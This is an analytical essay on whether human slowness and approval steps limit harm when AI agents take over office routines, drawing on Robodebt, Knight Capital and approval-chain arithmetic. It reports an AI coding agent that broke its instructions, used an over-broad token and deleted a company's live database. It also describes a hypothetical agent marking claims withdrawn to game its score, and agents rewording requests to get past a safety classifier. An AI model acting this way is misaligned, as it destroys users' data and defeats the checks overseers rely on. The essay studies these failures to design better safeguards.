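# Organisational inertia as a safety brake when AI agents replace human routines

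## What routines and inertia are, and why slowness might protect

Organisational inertia is the tendency of organisations, such as firms and public agencies, to keep working the way they already do. Economists and sociologists have mostly studied how it affects organisations' performance and survival. The use of AI agents in office work has given people another reason to study it. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software over many steps, without a person choosing each step. Some writers on AI safety now suspect that human slowness has been limiting the damage from mistakes all along. If they are right, an organisation that hands its work to agents may lose a safeguard that nobody had recognised.

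In an imaginary office that pays housing benefit, a new claim waits two weeks in a queue. A clerk then compares the stated income with the payslips, finds a payslip missing, writes to the claimant and waits for a reply. When it comes, the clerk enters a decision and passes the file to a checker, who rereads it and either signs it or sends it back. A payer releases the money in a weekly payment run. The three may spend a total of forty minutes on the claim, while the claimant waits six weeks.

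Almost all of that time is friction, meaning anything that adds time or effort between a decision and its effect, such as a queue, a form, a signature or a handover. Someone added the checker's signature to catch mistakes and fraud, so it is designed friction, which people add on purpose to reduce harm. The queue is incidental friction, which nobody chose and which exists because clerks are slow and cost money. The weekly payment run probably began as a convenience, but it also gives the office a few days to pull back a payment it has come to doubt.

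### Routines in principle and as performed

The clerk, the checker and the payer together carry out a routine, which is a repeated, recognisable pattern of work involving several people. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, the economists Nelson and Winter (1982) made routines the basic unit for explaining what firms do, and defined them as "regular and predictable behavior patterns". Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, in *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, identify three roles that the book gave routines. Routines act as genes, since they determine which firms survive in a given environment. They act as memory, because an organisation retains what it knows by doing it. They also act as truces between people with different goals. Managers may judge the clerk on claims closed and the checker on errors caught, and a settled sequence of steps spares the two from arguing over these competing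 goals on every file.

Herbert Simon and James March, writing in the 1940s and 1950s, valued routines because they save time and attention. A clerk with a ready response to a familiar case does not have to search for one. The six weeks are due to the waits between people rather than to the routine itself, so an office could keep the routine and remove most of the waits.

Routines do not have to be rigid either. Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, challenged the assumption that routines create inertia. Michigan State University's *Organizational Routines* site gives their definition of a routine as "repetitive, recognizable patterns of interdependent action carried out by multiple actors". They distinguish two aspects of a routine. The ostensive aspect is the routine in principle, the structure people have in mind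 when they speak of "how we process claims". The performative aspect is the routine as specific people carry it out on a given day, such as when a clerk telephones an employer instead of writing because the claimant is about to lose a flat.

The gap between the two can be wide. *The (N)Ever-Changing World* reports a test of invoice-processing records from four organisations. If routines work like fixed programs, such records should show a few stable action patterns, with unusual patterns arising mainly from unusual invoices. The researchers modelled each routine as a network of actions and used a first-order Markov model, in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current step, to test whether those probabilities stayed constant. They didn't, and the routines produced hundreds of distinct patterns, which changed significantly within five months for no apparent reason. Invoice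 processing is only one kind of work, and counting patterns doesn't show whether a change was a sensible repair or a sloppy shortcut. Still, people who appear to be repeating a procedure are often adjusting it as they go.

This kind of adjustment differs from reform. *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (2005) distinguishes varied responses within a stable routine from change in the routine itself. The clerk's telephone call is part of the existing routine, whereas dropping the second signature on small claims would change the routine, which is the kind of change organisations resist.

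### Why inert organisations survive

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave the best-known explanation of this resistance in 1984. They defined structural inertia as an organisation's resistance to changing its core features, relative to how fast its surroundings change. The core features are its goals, forms of authority, core technology and marketing strategy. A hospital that needs three years to reorganise is therefore inert if medicine and funding shift every year, but much less so if they shift every twenty years.

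Hannan and Freeman argue that customers, investors, courts and members value reliability, meaning consistent quality delivered on time, and accountability, meaning the ability to explain rationally how the organisation made its decisions and used its resources. An organisation can offer both only if it reproduces nearly the same structure every day, with the same roles, signing powers and sequence of records. But the habits and settled agreements that make this possible also make the structure hard to change. Organisations that reproduce themselves well therefore tend both to survive and to be inert. Hannan and Freeman thus derive inertia as a result of selection rather than assuming it. They expected inertia to grow with age, but found the effect of size harder to determine.

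In later formal versions of the theory, selection favours inertia more strongly when organisations are less able to foresee the effects of a change, as in complex and opaque organisations. This comes close to an argument for caution, since leaving the benefit office alone has some value if nobody can tell what reorganising it would do.

The value, however, is to the office. Hannan and Freeman's theory, which other researchers have since tested on real populations of organisations, explains which organisations last. Hannan and Freeman do not argue that the survivors are good for the public. An office can underpay disabled claimants by the same amount every month, document each decision perfectly and still survive. Harm to outsiders matters in the theory only so far as it threatens the organisation's survival. Safety benefits as a by-product, because an organisation that can account for its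 decisions has kept the records from which somebody could later reconstruct an error.

The everyday word "inertia" also covers more than Hannan and Freeman meant by it. It can mean resistance to changing a routine, slowness in carrying it out, or faithful repetition of the same steps. An organisation can easily have one of these without the others. A bank may have strong structural inertia but work fast, clearing millions of payments a day on software it has barely changed in thirty years. A small charity may take a month to answer a letter but change readily, reorganising itself every year.

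Faithful repetition is the least protective of them, because it repeats errors as reliably as good work. If the benefit office's written guidance leaves out a deduction for childcare costs, every clerk who follows it will underpay every parent until the guidance changes. Clerks who notice that the results look wrong may depart from the guidance and so reduce the harm. Resistance to change can also do harm, because it preserves bad old rules as well as keeping out bad new ones.

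AI agents may not affect slowness, faithful repetition and structural inertia in the same direction. They clearly reduce slowness. They may increase faithful repetition if a thousand copies work from the same instructions. Their effect on structural inertia is hard to predict. It could fall if a manager can rewrite those instructions in an afternoon, or rise if the organisation comes to depend on a system that none of the remaining staff understand well enough to change.

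### How delay could limit harm

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that friction works as a brake, and that organisations should not reflexively remove the institutional, legal and procedural frictions that slow decisions or constrain unilateral action. These frictions dampen feedback loops that would otherwise run away, and they keep a complex system from settling too early on a brittle arrangement. The paper recommends mandatory delays and multi-step approval for AI-driven decisions with large or irreversible consequences, institutional separation between model development and deployment, and limits on the speed and scale of deployment in safety-critical fields. It cites precedents in finance, aviation and nuclear command, where people under intense competitive pressure accept friction to avoid cascading failures.

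Those precedents are all designed friction, which engineers and regulators put where they expected trouble. They give little support to the idea that incidental friction, like the queue in the benefit office, also protects, and this is the kind that agents remove first. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) offers better support, observing that many institutions depend on large-scale action taking a lot of effort. Anyone could always have submitted hundreds of comments, applications or filings, but the labour put people off, which made it a safeguard that nobody had designed. AI can reduce that labour enough for submissions to overwhelm offices that expect human volumes.

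Some arithmetic helps to show when a delay inside the office does similar work. Suppose that a faulty rule leads staff to approve *w* wrong payments a day, that money leaves *D* days after approval, and that the office takes *N* days to notice the fault. Its response time, the time from noticing that something is wrong to stopping it, is *R* days. If staff can cancel every payment still waiting, the number of wrong payments that go out is

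*w* × (*N* + *R* − *D*),

or none if *D* is longer than *N* and *R* together. With four wrong approvals a day and thirty days to notice and stop, immediate payment lets 120 through, while a ten-day wait cuts the number to 80. But this holds only if somebody can find the fault during the wait. If the first sign of trouble is a complaint from a claimant who has received the wrong amount, the wait postpones the complaint by the same ten days. *N* grows by ten, and the number goes back to 120.

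The queue in front of the clerk works differently, because nobody can inspect a decision the clerk has not yet taken. It reflects a limit on how many decisions the office takes in a day, and therefore on *w*. The protection this gives also depends on how the office discovers faults. If it discovers them on a calendar, say at a monthly audit, a tenfold increase in speed means ten times as many wrong decisions by the time of the audit. If it discovers them by reading one file in fifty, a faster office sooner reaches a file that reveals the fault, and the number of wrong decisions by then is about the same as before. In that case, the extra wrong decisions come after discovery, during the response time.

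In both cases the protection comes from what people do with the time. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that safety-critical fields stay safe by keeping open the pathways through which people report errors, contest them, learn from them and recover, rather than by eliminating mistakes. On that account, a delay without such a pathway offers no protection.

### The case that friction is mostly waste

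A sceptic can go further and argue that most friction protects nobody. To the claimant, forms and waiting are only a burden. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) draws on research into such administrative burdens, which include the practical effort of completing each step and the emotional toll of repeated contact with officials. Agents can lower both. In the paper's simple model, people submit a request when the benefit they expect outweighs the burden of submitting it. A burdensome form therefore turns away anyone for whom the effort is too great, including people entitled to the money. It is a poor filter for error or fraud, because a determined fraudster may find the form easier than a sick claimant does.

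The same model also implies that if agents make requests easier to submit, requests will multiply, and some people may deliberately overwhelm an office. This is the paper's main concern, and it is awkward for the sceptic because the burden that kept out deserving claimants also kept the office's workload manageable. That is a reason to find a fairer way of managing demand, but also not to assume that the old burden did nothing.

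Friction also slows repair. When the benefit office learns that its guidance is wrong, the correction has to pass through a drafting team, a signature and a training day, and each step lengthens *R*. A family that the office has underpaid has to wait in an appeals queue. Some research on approvals suggests that even the checker's signature, the only friction in the example that someone designed, may catch fewer errors than its designers hoped.

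Evidence from AI systems is partly consistent with this. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) compared seven ways of organising groups of agents on 8,000 simulated tasks and examined runs of real language models on software repair, legal review and other work. Arrangements that imitated human organisations often did worse when they added handovers that lost information, discussion among agents prone to the same errors, and extra checking. Arrangements in which agents worked from a shared, inspectable record did better. In Liu's account, each handover takes effort to make a task's context usable by the recipient, and is worthwhile only if the gains from specialisation, parallel work, diversity and verification outweigh that effort.

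How far this bears on safety depends on the yardstick. Liu scored each arrangement by its collective efficiency,

*CE* = *Q* × *P* / (1 + λ × *Cost*),

where *Q* is the quality of the work, *P* the probability of success, and λ the weight that the formula gives to costs, verification among them. A check lowers the score whenever it costs something and finds nothing. One that prevents a ruinous error once in 50,000 cases would look like waste in a sample of 8,000. Liu's results are good evidence that copying a human chain of handovers is an inefficient way to organise agents. They are much weaker evidence that the chain never stopped anything serious.

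### When an agent takes over the routine

A clerk who asks a chatbot to summarise a pile of payslips is still performing the routine, because the clerk reads the summary, decides, and passes the file on at a human pace. An agent takes over the routine when it opens the claim, requests the missing payslip, reaches a decision and passes the file on without a person choosing those steps. The office may hand over only the clerk's role, and then the checker still reads each file and soon has far too many. Or it may hand over the whole sequence to a group of agents that take different roles, communicate with one another and work towards a common goal. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a group an AI organisation.

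A diagram of an AI organisation can look just like one of the office it replaces. Liu finds that groups of agents perform routines, which appear in their logs as repeated sequences of planning, retrieval, solving and verification. These routines run without the trust, professional identity and accountability that help sustain human ones. A reviewing agent reviews because a prompt, a set of permissions and a validation rule lead it to do so, and whoever edits the prompt can end the review.

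This affects the roles that Nelson and Winter gave to routines. The truce between clerk and checker rested on two people having different interests, which two copies of one model may not have. The office's memory moves from its staff into prompts and stored records, so fewer people know what a normal claim looks like. Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) add that routines connect people and give them a shared understanding of the larger picture, which is how a payer learns whom to ring about an odd-looking file. Managers who automate a routine also tend to work from the ostensive version, the one in the manual, so the unwritten adjustments that clerks made in performance may never reach the agent.

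Few organisations will hand all their work to agents at once. Liu expects agents to work mostly inside existing organisations, with lawyers still answerable for advice and engineers for what they deploy. Liu therefore focuses on designing the boundary between agents and people, which means deciding which outputs may cross it, what evidence must accompany them, and where human judgement stays mandatory.

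Agents can also be misaligned, which differs from making an ordinary error. Misaligned behaviour departs from what an AI system's developers or users intend, whether or not it breaks anything at once. An agent that misreads a payslip has made an error, but one that marks difficult claims as withdrawn because its operators score it on claims closed is misaligned, even in a week when every one of those claimants reapplies. Großmann insists on separating misalignment from harm, since an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. He also wants the intention fixed in advance, because almost any bad outcome can look "unintended" in hindsight. Shen and colleagues do this by measuring how far agents depart from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Misaligned behaviour that does no visible harm produces no complaints, so if the benefit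 office relies on complaints, it may take a very long time to notice the problem.

The claim that inertia protects can be tested by asking whether, given the same error or misaligned behaviour, less harm occurs before someone stops it when people perform the routine than when agents do. If so, the next questions are which part of the human routine accounts for the difference, and whether agents remove that part or merely allow managers to remove it.

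The supposed brake has five such parts. The first is time to notice and stop an error, such as the days between the clerk's decision and the payment run. The second is approval, since the checker has to sign and can decline. Third, new practices take hold slowly, so a bad instruction from head office may reach some clerks months after others, or never. Fourth, people can refuse, question or stall, as a clerk might if ordered to reject every claim with a missing payslip. Fifth, organisations keep their units apart. A mistake in the housing benefit office does not automatically become a mistake in the tax office, because the two have different staff, files and managers. Coupling is how directly and quickly a change in one part of an organisation affects another, and it is loose between these two offices as long as they do not run on the same agents.

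## Time to notice and stop an error

An organisation with a faulty rule keeps applying it until somebody notices, and then goes on applying it until somebody stops it. Suppose that people notice after *N* faulty actions, that the organisation takes *r* faulty actions a week, and that its response time is *S* weeks. The total number of faulty actions is then

*N* + *r* × *S*.

*N* was a number of days in the earlier arithmetic for the benefit office, but here it is a number of actions, because many faults are noticed only after enough people have suffered from them and complained.

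Suppose an office makes 500 wrong decisions before anyone sees a pattern in the complaints, and then needs twelve weeks to correct the rule. Automation makes the office work 52 times as fast, while the twelve-week response time either stays the same or shrinks by the same factor.

| | *r* (per week) | *S* | Before noticing | During the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 100 | 12 weeks | 500 | 1,200 | 1,700 |
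| Automation, same response time | 5,200 | 12 weeks | 500 | 62,400 | 62,900 |
| Automation, shorter response time | 5,200 | about 1.6 days | 500 | 1,200 | 1,700 |

The automated office notices the error sooner because it reaches its 500th wrong decision in less than a day, whereas the clerks take five weeks. It still makes 37 times as many wrong decisions, because the twelve-week response time is the same for both. Courts list hearings months ahead, boards meet every quarter and auditors come once a year, however many decisions the office makes. Slow work protects people where the response time doesn't depend on the pace of work. An office that can suspend a rule within two days gets much the same protection without working slowly.

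Holding *N* constant favours automation. Claimants have to receive a wrong decision and complain about it, which takes time however fast the office makes decisions. If this takes three weeks, the clerks make another 300 wrong decisions in that time, and the automated office makes another 15,600. Automation can also raise *N* by removing the people who would have noticed the error. A clerk may find the tenth result odd, but if nobody reads the files, the office has to wait for claimants to object.

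### Robodebt

The figure of 52 comes from Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which the government used an automated system to claim back benefits it believed it had overpaid. The Department of Human Services had been investigating differences between recipients' declared income and their tax records since 1991. In July 2017, Meers, Durvasula and colleagues at the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about government agencies, compared the old and new procedures in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*. They report that the department previously had enough staff to investigate about 20,000 discrepancies a year. With the new system it sent about 20,000 letters a week, and it expected to make some 783,000 assessments in 2016–17.

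The old work was slow because compliance officers looked for evidence. An officer asked the recipient for payslips and, if these did not settle the matter, generally used legal powers to obtain payroll records from the employer. Officers needed these records because Australian law bases benefits on a person's earnings in each fortnight, whereas the tax office supplied an annual figure. Departmental guidelines let officers spread that figure evenly over the fortnights only after they had tried every other way to find out what the person had earned.

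This averaging goes wrong for anyone with irregular work. Someone who earns $26,000 in six months and then spends six months on benefits averages $1,000 a fortnight over the year. The department could then claim back benefits it had paid correctly.

Robodebt made income averaging the department's default. According to the public inquiry's overview, reprinted by the *Tasmanian Times* in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the department wrote to recipients about a discrepancy and left them to explain it online. If they did not reply, or confirmed the annual figure, the system averaged it and raised a debt. In most cases no officer was meant to take part. The department left its compliance telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

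Removing the officers raised *r* and could also raise the share of results that were wrong. While staff time was scarce, the department had to choose the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, and the Royal Commission thought that these had probably yielded most of the money there was to find. The hundreds of thousands of extra files were weaker cases. The officers had also been best placed to see that an average did not match the payslips.

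By 27 January 2017 the system had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, roughly 5,000 a week since its full launch in September. *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) gives a reported error rate of 20 per cent, or about 4,000 wrong notices a week. This is probably too low for *r*, because averaged income alone could not establish that anyone owed a debt.

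People outside the department noticed within about three months. Newspapers, a member of parliament and the national council of social services were all objecting in December 2016. Formal complaints were a much weaker signal. The Ombudsman told the Parliament of Australia that it received 331 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and March 2017. A Senate committee estimated in the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background* that the system affected at least 200,000 people over the same months. The Ombudsman therefore received at most one complaint for every 600 people affected.

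In late 2014, before any of them saw the problem, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. If an error counts as noticed once somebody in government knows of it, *N* was zero and every wrongful debt was raised during the response time.

### Almost three years to stop

The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty were apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should then have abandoned or drastically revised it. On 19 November 2019, about 150 weeks later, a minister announced the end of debts based solely on averaging.

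Much of that time was spent waiting for people and institutions that kept their own timetables. The criticism peaked over the Christmas holidays. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, records that the department's head, its chief counsel and its most senior social security lawyer were all on leave. The acting head, whose background was in property and procurement, asked where the law permitted averaging and was told that finding the answer would be very complex. A senior manager later testified that she had suggested declaring a major incident and her superior had immediately dismissed the idea.

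The department paused the system in January 2017 to improve it, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, although the Senate committee's figure of 20,000 letters a week covers the period to March. So stopping the system was technically easy, but the department resumed it after the Ombudsman reported in April that it followed the law. In July, Meers and colleagues still described the debts it raised as accurate decisions based on the information available to the department.

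Later warnings had even less effect. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews official decisions, set aside individual debts because averaging did not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions. In August 2018 a law firm advised in draft that the method was unlawful, but nobody finalised the advice or acted on it. Two Federal Court cases in 2019 finally brought the question to the Solicitor-General, whose advice in September ended the scheme within about two months.

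Figures in the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission allow a rough test of the model. The department carried out 220,439 reviews before 2017, and 928,751 under two later versions of the programme. About four-fifths of the reviews therefore came after the public alarm, in the part of the total represented by *r* × *S*. The split is only approximate because these are reviews rather than wrongful debts, and some recipients showed that they owed nothing.

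Had clerks applied the same faulty rule at the old pace of 20,000 files a year, they would have reviewed about 58,000 files in those 150 weeks. To keep the number that low at the automated pace, the government would have had to stop within about nine weeks, by early March 2017. It could have decided to stop in March if it had wanted to, but the Ombudsman's report did not appear until April.

### How much of the harm came from speed

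Robodebt is a poor test of the effect of speed, because the government changed several things at once. The method was unlawful at any speed, although working faster produced more wrongful debts. In 2015 the department had tried a version in which staff handled the cases instead of software but could still raise a debt from tax data alone. Careful clerks who followed that rule would have raised wrongful debts too. An automated system that used real payslips could have handled far more cases without most of the harm.

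The burden of proof had also moved to recipients, who had to find records going back five years or more, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. A slow office could impose the same burden, but here it is hard to separate from the speed, because officers had spent their time obtaining payroll records. The department became fast largely because it stopped looking for this evidence, which would have shown its mistakes. Meers and colleagues describe the decision to rely on tax data instead as fundamental to the system's efficiency and scale.

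Officials also ignored or hid warnings about Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had deliberately misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and that another had deliberately misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Pace matters even when officials are dishonest, and this is where incidental friction has its best claim to be a safeguard. A shortage of clerks limits the number of victims even if the people who can stop the work don't want to, whereas a faster response helps only if they do.

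The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several proposals that would shorten the response to an error. It recommended that officials bring significant tribunal rulings to the attention of senior staff, and that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also proposed that the Department of Social Services either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why it had not. That deadline would have mattered in August 2018, but it is still suited to the pace of manual work. At its average rate after 2016, the department would have completed about 80,000 more reviews in three months.

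Robodebt was also a fixed-rule system, not an AI agent. The Royal Commission described its automation as "extremely rigid", with no ability to go beyond specific, defined actions, in a passage quoted in iTnews's *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Such systems repeat a fault until somebody edits them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* covers a later Australian case, in which the automated system stayed the same after the law on cancelling benefits changed.

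An agent could write to employers and read payslips for thousands of people a week, doing much of what the officers did, but faster. But its mistakes might vary from file to file. Every averaged debt had the same flaw, so a journalist who understood one case could explain them all. If an agent wrongs each claimant for a different apparent reason, people may need many more cases to recognise a common cause, which would raise *N*.

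### Knight Capital and the 45-minute response

On 1 August 2012, a trading error cost Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, even though the people in charge immediately tried to stop it. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The loss brought it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

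The fault lay in a router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault back nine years. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left the code in place. The function had a counter that stopped it once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function.

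In July 2012 Knight wrote new code that reused the switch for the old function. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight installed the code in stages over several days, but this gave nobody a chance to see the mistake because customers could not use the new service until 1 August. That morning, the first orders for the service to reach the eighth server set off the old function. With the counter gone, the function had no signal to stop. From 212 customer orders it produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 90,000 a minute.

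Knight had several chances to notice the error. From about 8 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the name of the old function. The market opened at 9:30, so the firm had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it lost any money. But Knight had not set these messages up as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. From then on, nearly all the damage was due to the time the firm took to respond.

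The staff could see that something was wrong but could not identify the problem. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits for each account, raised no automatic alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers searched for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old function on those servers too and increased the losses.

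The engineers were trying to repair the router when they only needed to switch it off. Finding the cause of a fault may take hours, but staff can disconnect a system without knowing what is wrong with it. An organisation can therefore greatly shorten its response time by allowing staff to stop a system before investigating the fault, or by setting a limit that stops it automatically.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end, the firm held unintended positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. At that average pace, the router would have passed $2 million in about a second. The account also held positions from other sources, so a limit that low might have halted legitimate trading on ordinary days. But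 even a $200 million limit, if it could block orders, would have stopped the router within about a minute and a half.

Human traders could not have made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, so their slowness had once protected firms like Knight from errors on that scale. No large broker could have gone back to manual trading. The SEC concluded that without suitable controls, speed "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The only practical substitute for slow work was a response as fast as the machine's trading. Knight's router, like Robodebt, was conventional software, and agents add a difficulty that Knight did not face. A limit on the size of a trading position is easy to define, but an agent that handles benefit claims or edits software may do harm that no single number measures.

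### PocketOS and the single irreversible act

The model counts faulty actions and treats them as equal. This works for debts and trades, where most of the harm comes from the number of faulty ones. It is of little use for a single action that does all its harm at once.

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, described the events in a public statement, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when its login details failed to match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. In an unrelated file it found a token,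 a stored key that authorises commands. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also authorised deletions. The agent sent one command, and by Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so these were deleted too, and the latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

In the model's terms, *N* was one, so there was nothing left to stop. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, faster than most organisations could react, but even a one-minute response would not have prevented the deletion.

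The agent's behaviour was also misaligned, because its instructions forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested. When asked afterwards to explain, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. This explanation, which Crane presents as a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible account of its conduct whether or not the account is true. The broken instruction is better evidence, and it shows that a written rule did not restrain the agent.

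Several ordinary precautions would have helped. The command would have failed if the token could only manage web addresses. Crane says that every Railway token in effect gave full access. Railway disputes this in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, listing narrower tokens but conceding that the process of creating one did not make the right choice obvious. If the backups had been stored separately, recovery would have taken a few hours.

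Railway already had the most relevant safeguard, but only on its website, where customers had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. Deletions through its programming interface, which scripts and agents use, took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume this way eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window covered only the website. Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that it had extended the window to the programming interface after the PocketOS deletion.

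An engineer who sent the same command would have deleted the database just as fast, so human slowness would not have protected PocketOS. Railway had deliberately added friction to the route that people usually took, but the agent took a different one. Abdelwahab now recommends that designers "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

Such a window makes response time matter again. With 48 hours to undo the deletion, Crane's ten-minute response would have been fast enough. The window doesn't help if nobody looks in time, as might happen with an archive that staff open once a year, or if the act can't be undone, such as sending customers' records to a stranger.

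Railway eventually recovered the data, and Abdelwahab explains that it keeps separate copies for disasters. But more than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Meanwhile, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the Saturday helping the firms rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails. Even when an organisation cannot stop an act that is over in seconds, it may still be able to limit the harm by repairing the damage quickly.

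Robodebt, too, caused both reversible and irreversible harm. The government refunded $746 million to some 381,000 people and cancelled the remaining debts. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of $548.5 million, which, according to The New Daily (2026), brought the scheme's total cost to more than $2.4 billion. The newspaper also reports that some people had gone without food and that others had taken their own lives. No refund could repair even one such death for the person's family. A low *r* makes such a loss less likely because fewer people receive a wrongful demand, but a quick stop helps only those who have not yet received one.

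If an action may be irreversible, the protection has to come before it. Crane's first demand was for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as an approval by text message or email. Whether this would have saved the database depends on how clearly the request described the deletion. Crane would almost certainly have refused a request to delete PocketOS's live data, but might have approved one that gave only the volume's identification number in the middle of a busy Friday afternoon.

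## Approval steps and the people who review

An approval step stops work until someone other than its author agrees to it. The confirmation Crane wanted before any deletion and the checker's signature in the benefit office are both examples. Such a step works only if the reviewer recognises a bad item. Reviewers often don't, and a common remedy is to add more reviewers.

### A chain of approvals as a filter

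In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and sometimes accept bad ones. How often the organisation makes each error depends on how it arranges its members. At one extreme, which they called a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer in a chain approves it. At the other, a polyarchy, several people can each approve a project alone, so a project that one rejects may still pass with another.

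Suppose a reviewer passes 20 per cent of bad items and 90 per cent of good ones. If three such reviewers must all approve an item, and their mistakes are unrelated, the probability that a bad item passes is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. The probability that a good item passes is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent. The results are very different if only some of the three must approve.

| Arrangement | Bad items passed | Good items passed |
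|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 90% |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 0.8% | 72.9% |
| Three reviewers, two must approve | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| Three reviewers, any one can approve | 48.8% | 99.9% |

Requiring another signature blocks more good items as well as more bad ones. Take 1,000 benefit claims, 50 of which the office ought to refuse. A single checker lets through 10 of the 50 and wrongly turns down 95 of the other 950. If each claim must pass three independent checkers with the same error rates, fewer than one bad claim gets through on average, but 257 people who are entitled to the money are turned down. Whether the extra checkers are worthwhile depends on the harm from each kind of error and the cost of checking. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) weighs these against each other to find the best number of reviewers. An office that can recover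 a wrong payment may need only one signature, while a company about to delete its customers' records might want three.

Anthropic has measured the same trade-off in Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before running commands or changing files. In a newer setting called auto mode, an AI classifier decides instead. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier's fast first stage checks each command and leans towards blocking it. A slower second stage rechecks only the blocked commands and can allow them. The pair is therefore a polyarchy, because a command runs if either stage approves it.

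In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless commands and let through 6.6 per cent of the dangerous ones that agents had attempted in real sessions. Adding the second stage cut the share of harmless commands blocked to 0.4 per cent but raised the share of dangerous commands let through to 17 per cent. Anthropic accepted this because the first stage's false alarms would have brought back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove. The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 commands, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

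An agent can also get more bad items past a strict reviewer by trying again. A clerk whose file comes back has to do more work on it and may be embarrassed to submit it unchanged, but an agent can reword a request and resubmit it within seconds. If a reviewer who passes 20 per cent of bad items judged every attempt afresh, three attempts would get 48.8 per cent of them through, as the last row of the table shows. The true figure is probably lower, because a reviewer who has refused a request once is likely to refuse a similar one. Still, it makes sense to limit the number of attempts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the agent goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

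### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

The chain passes only 0.8 per cent of bad items if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. But reviewers often make shared errors, which are mistakes with a common cause. Reviewers who learned from the same faulty guidance will pass the same faulty claims, and those who read only the clerk's summary will all miss what the clerk left out. Some may also sign because a colleague already has.

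Suppose that on half of the bad items the three reviewers think so alike that they either all approve or all refuse. On the other half they judge independently. Each reviewer still passes 20 per cent of bad items, but the chain now passes

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 10.4%,

which is thirteen times as many as before. Adding more reviewers hardly helps, because even an endless chain would pass 10 per cent. Meanwhile each new reviewer may go on refusing good items for reasons of their own. Three independent reviewers deciding by majority would also pass 10.4 per cent of bad items, and they would pass 97.2 per cent of good ones instead of 72.9.

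Many regulated firms follow a rule called segregation of duties, under which someone other than the person who made a change must approve it. According to DORA, a Google research group that studies how organisations deliver software, the rule is meant to stop any individual from controlling a process from end to end. If an organisation gives both the clerk's and the checker's roles to AI agents, the two may look like separate parties in the approval log but run on the same model, in which case they may well miss the same things.

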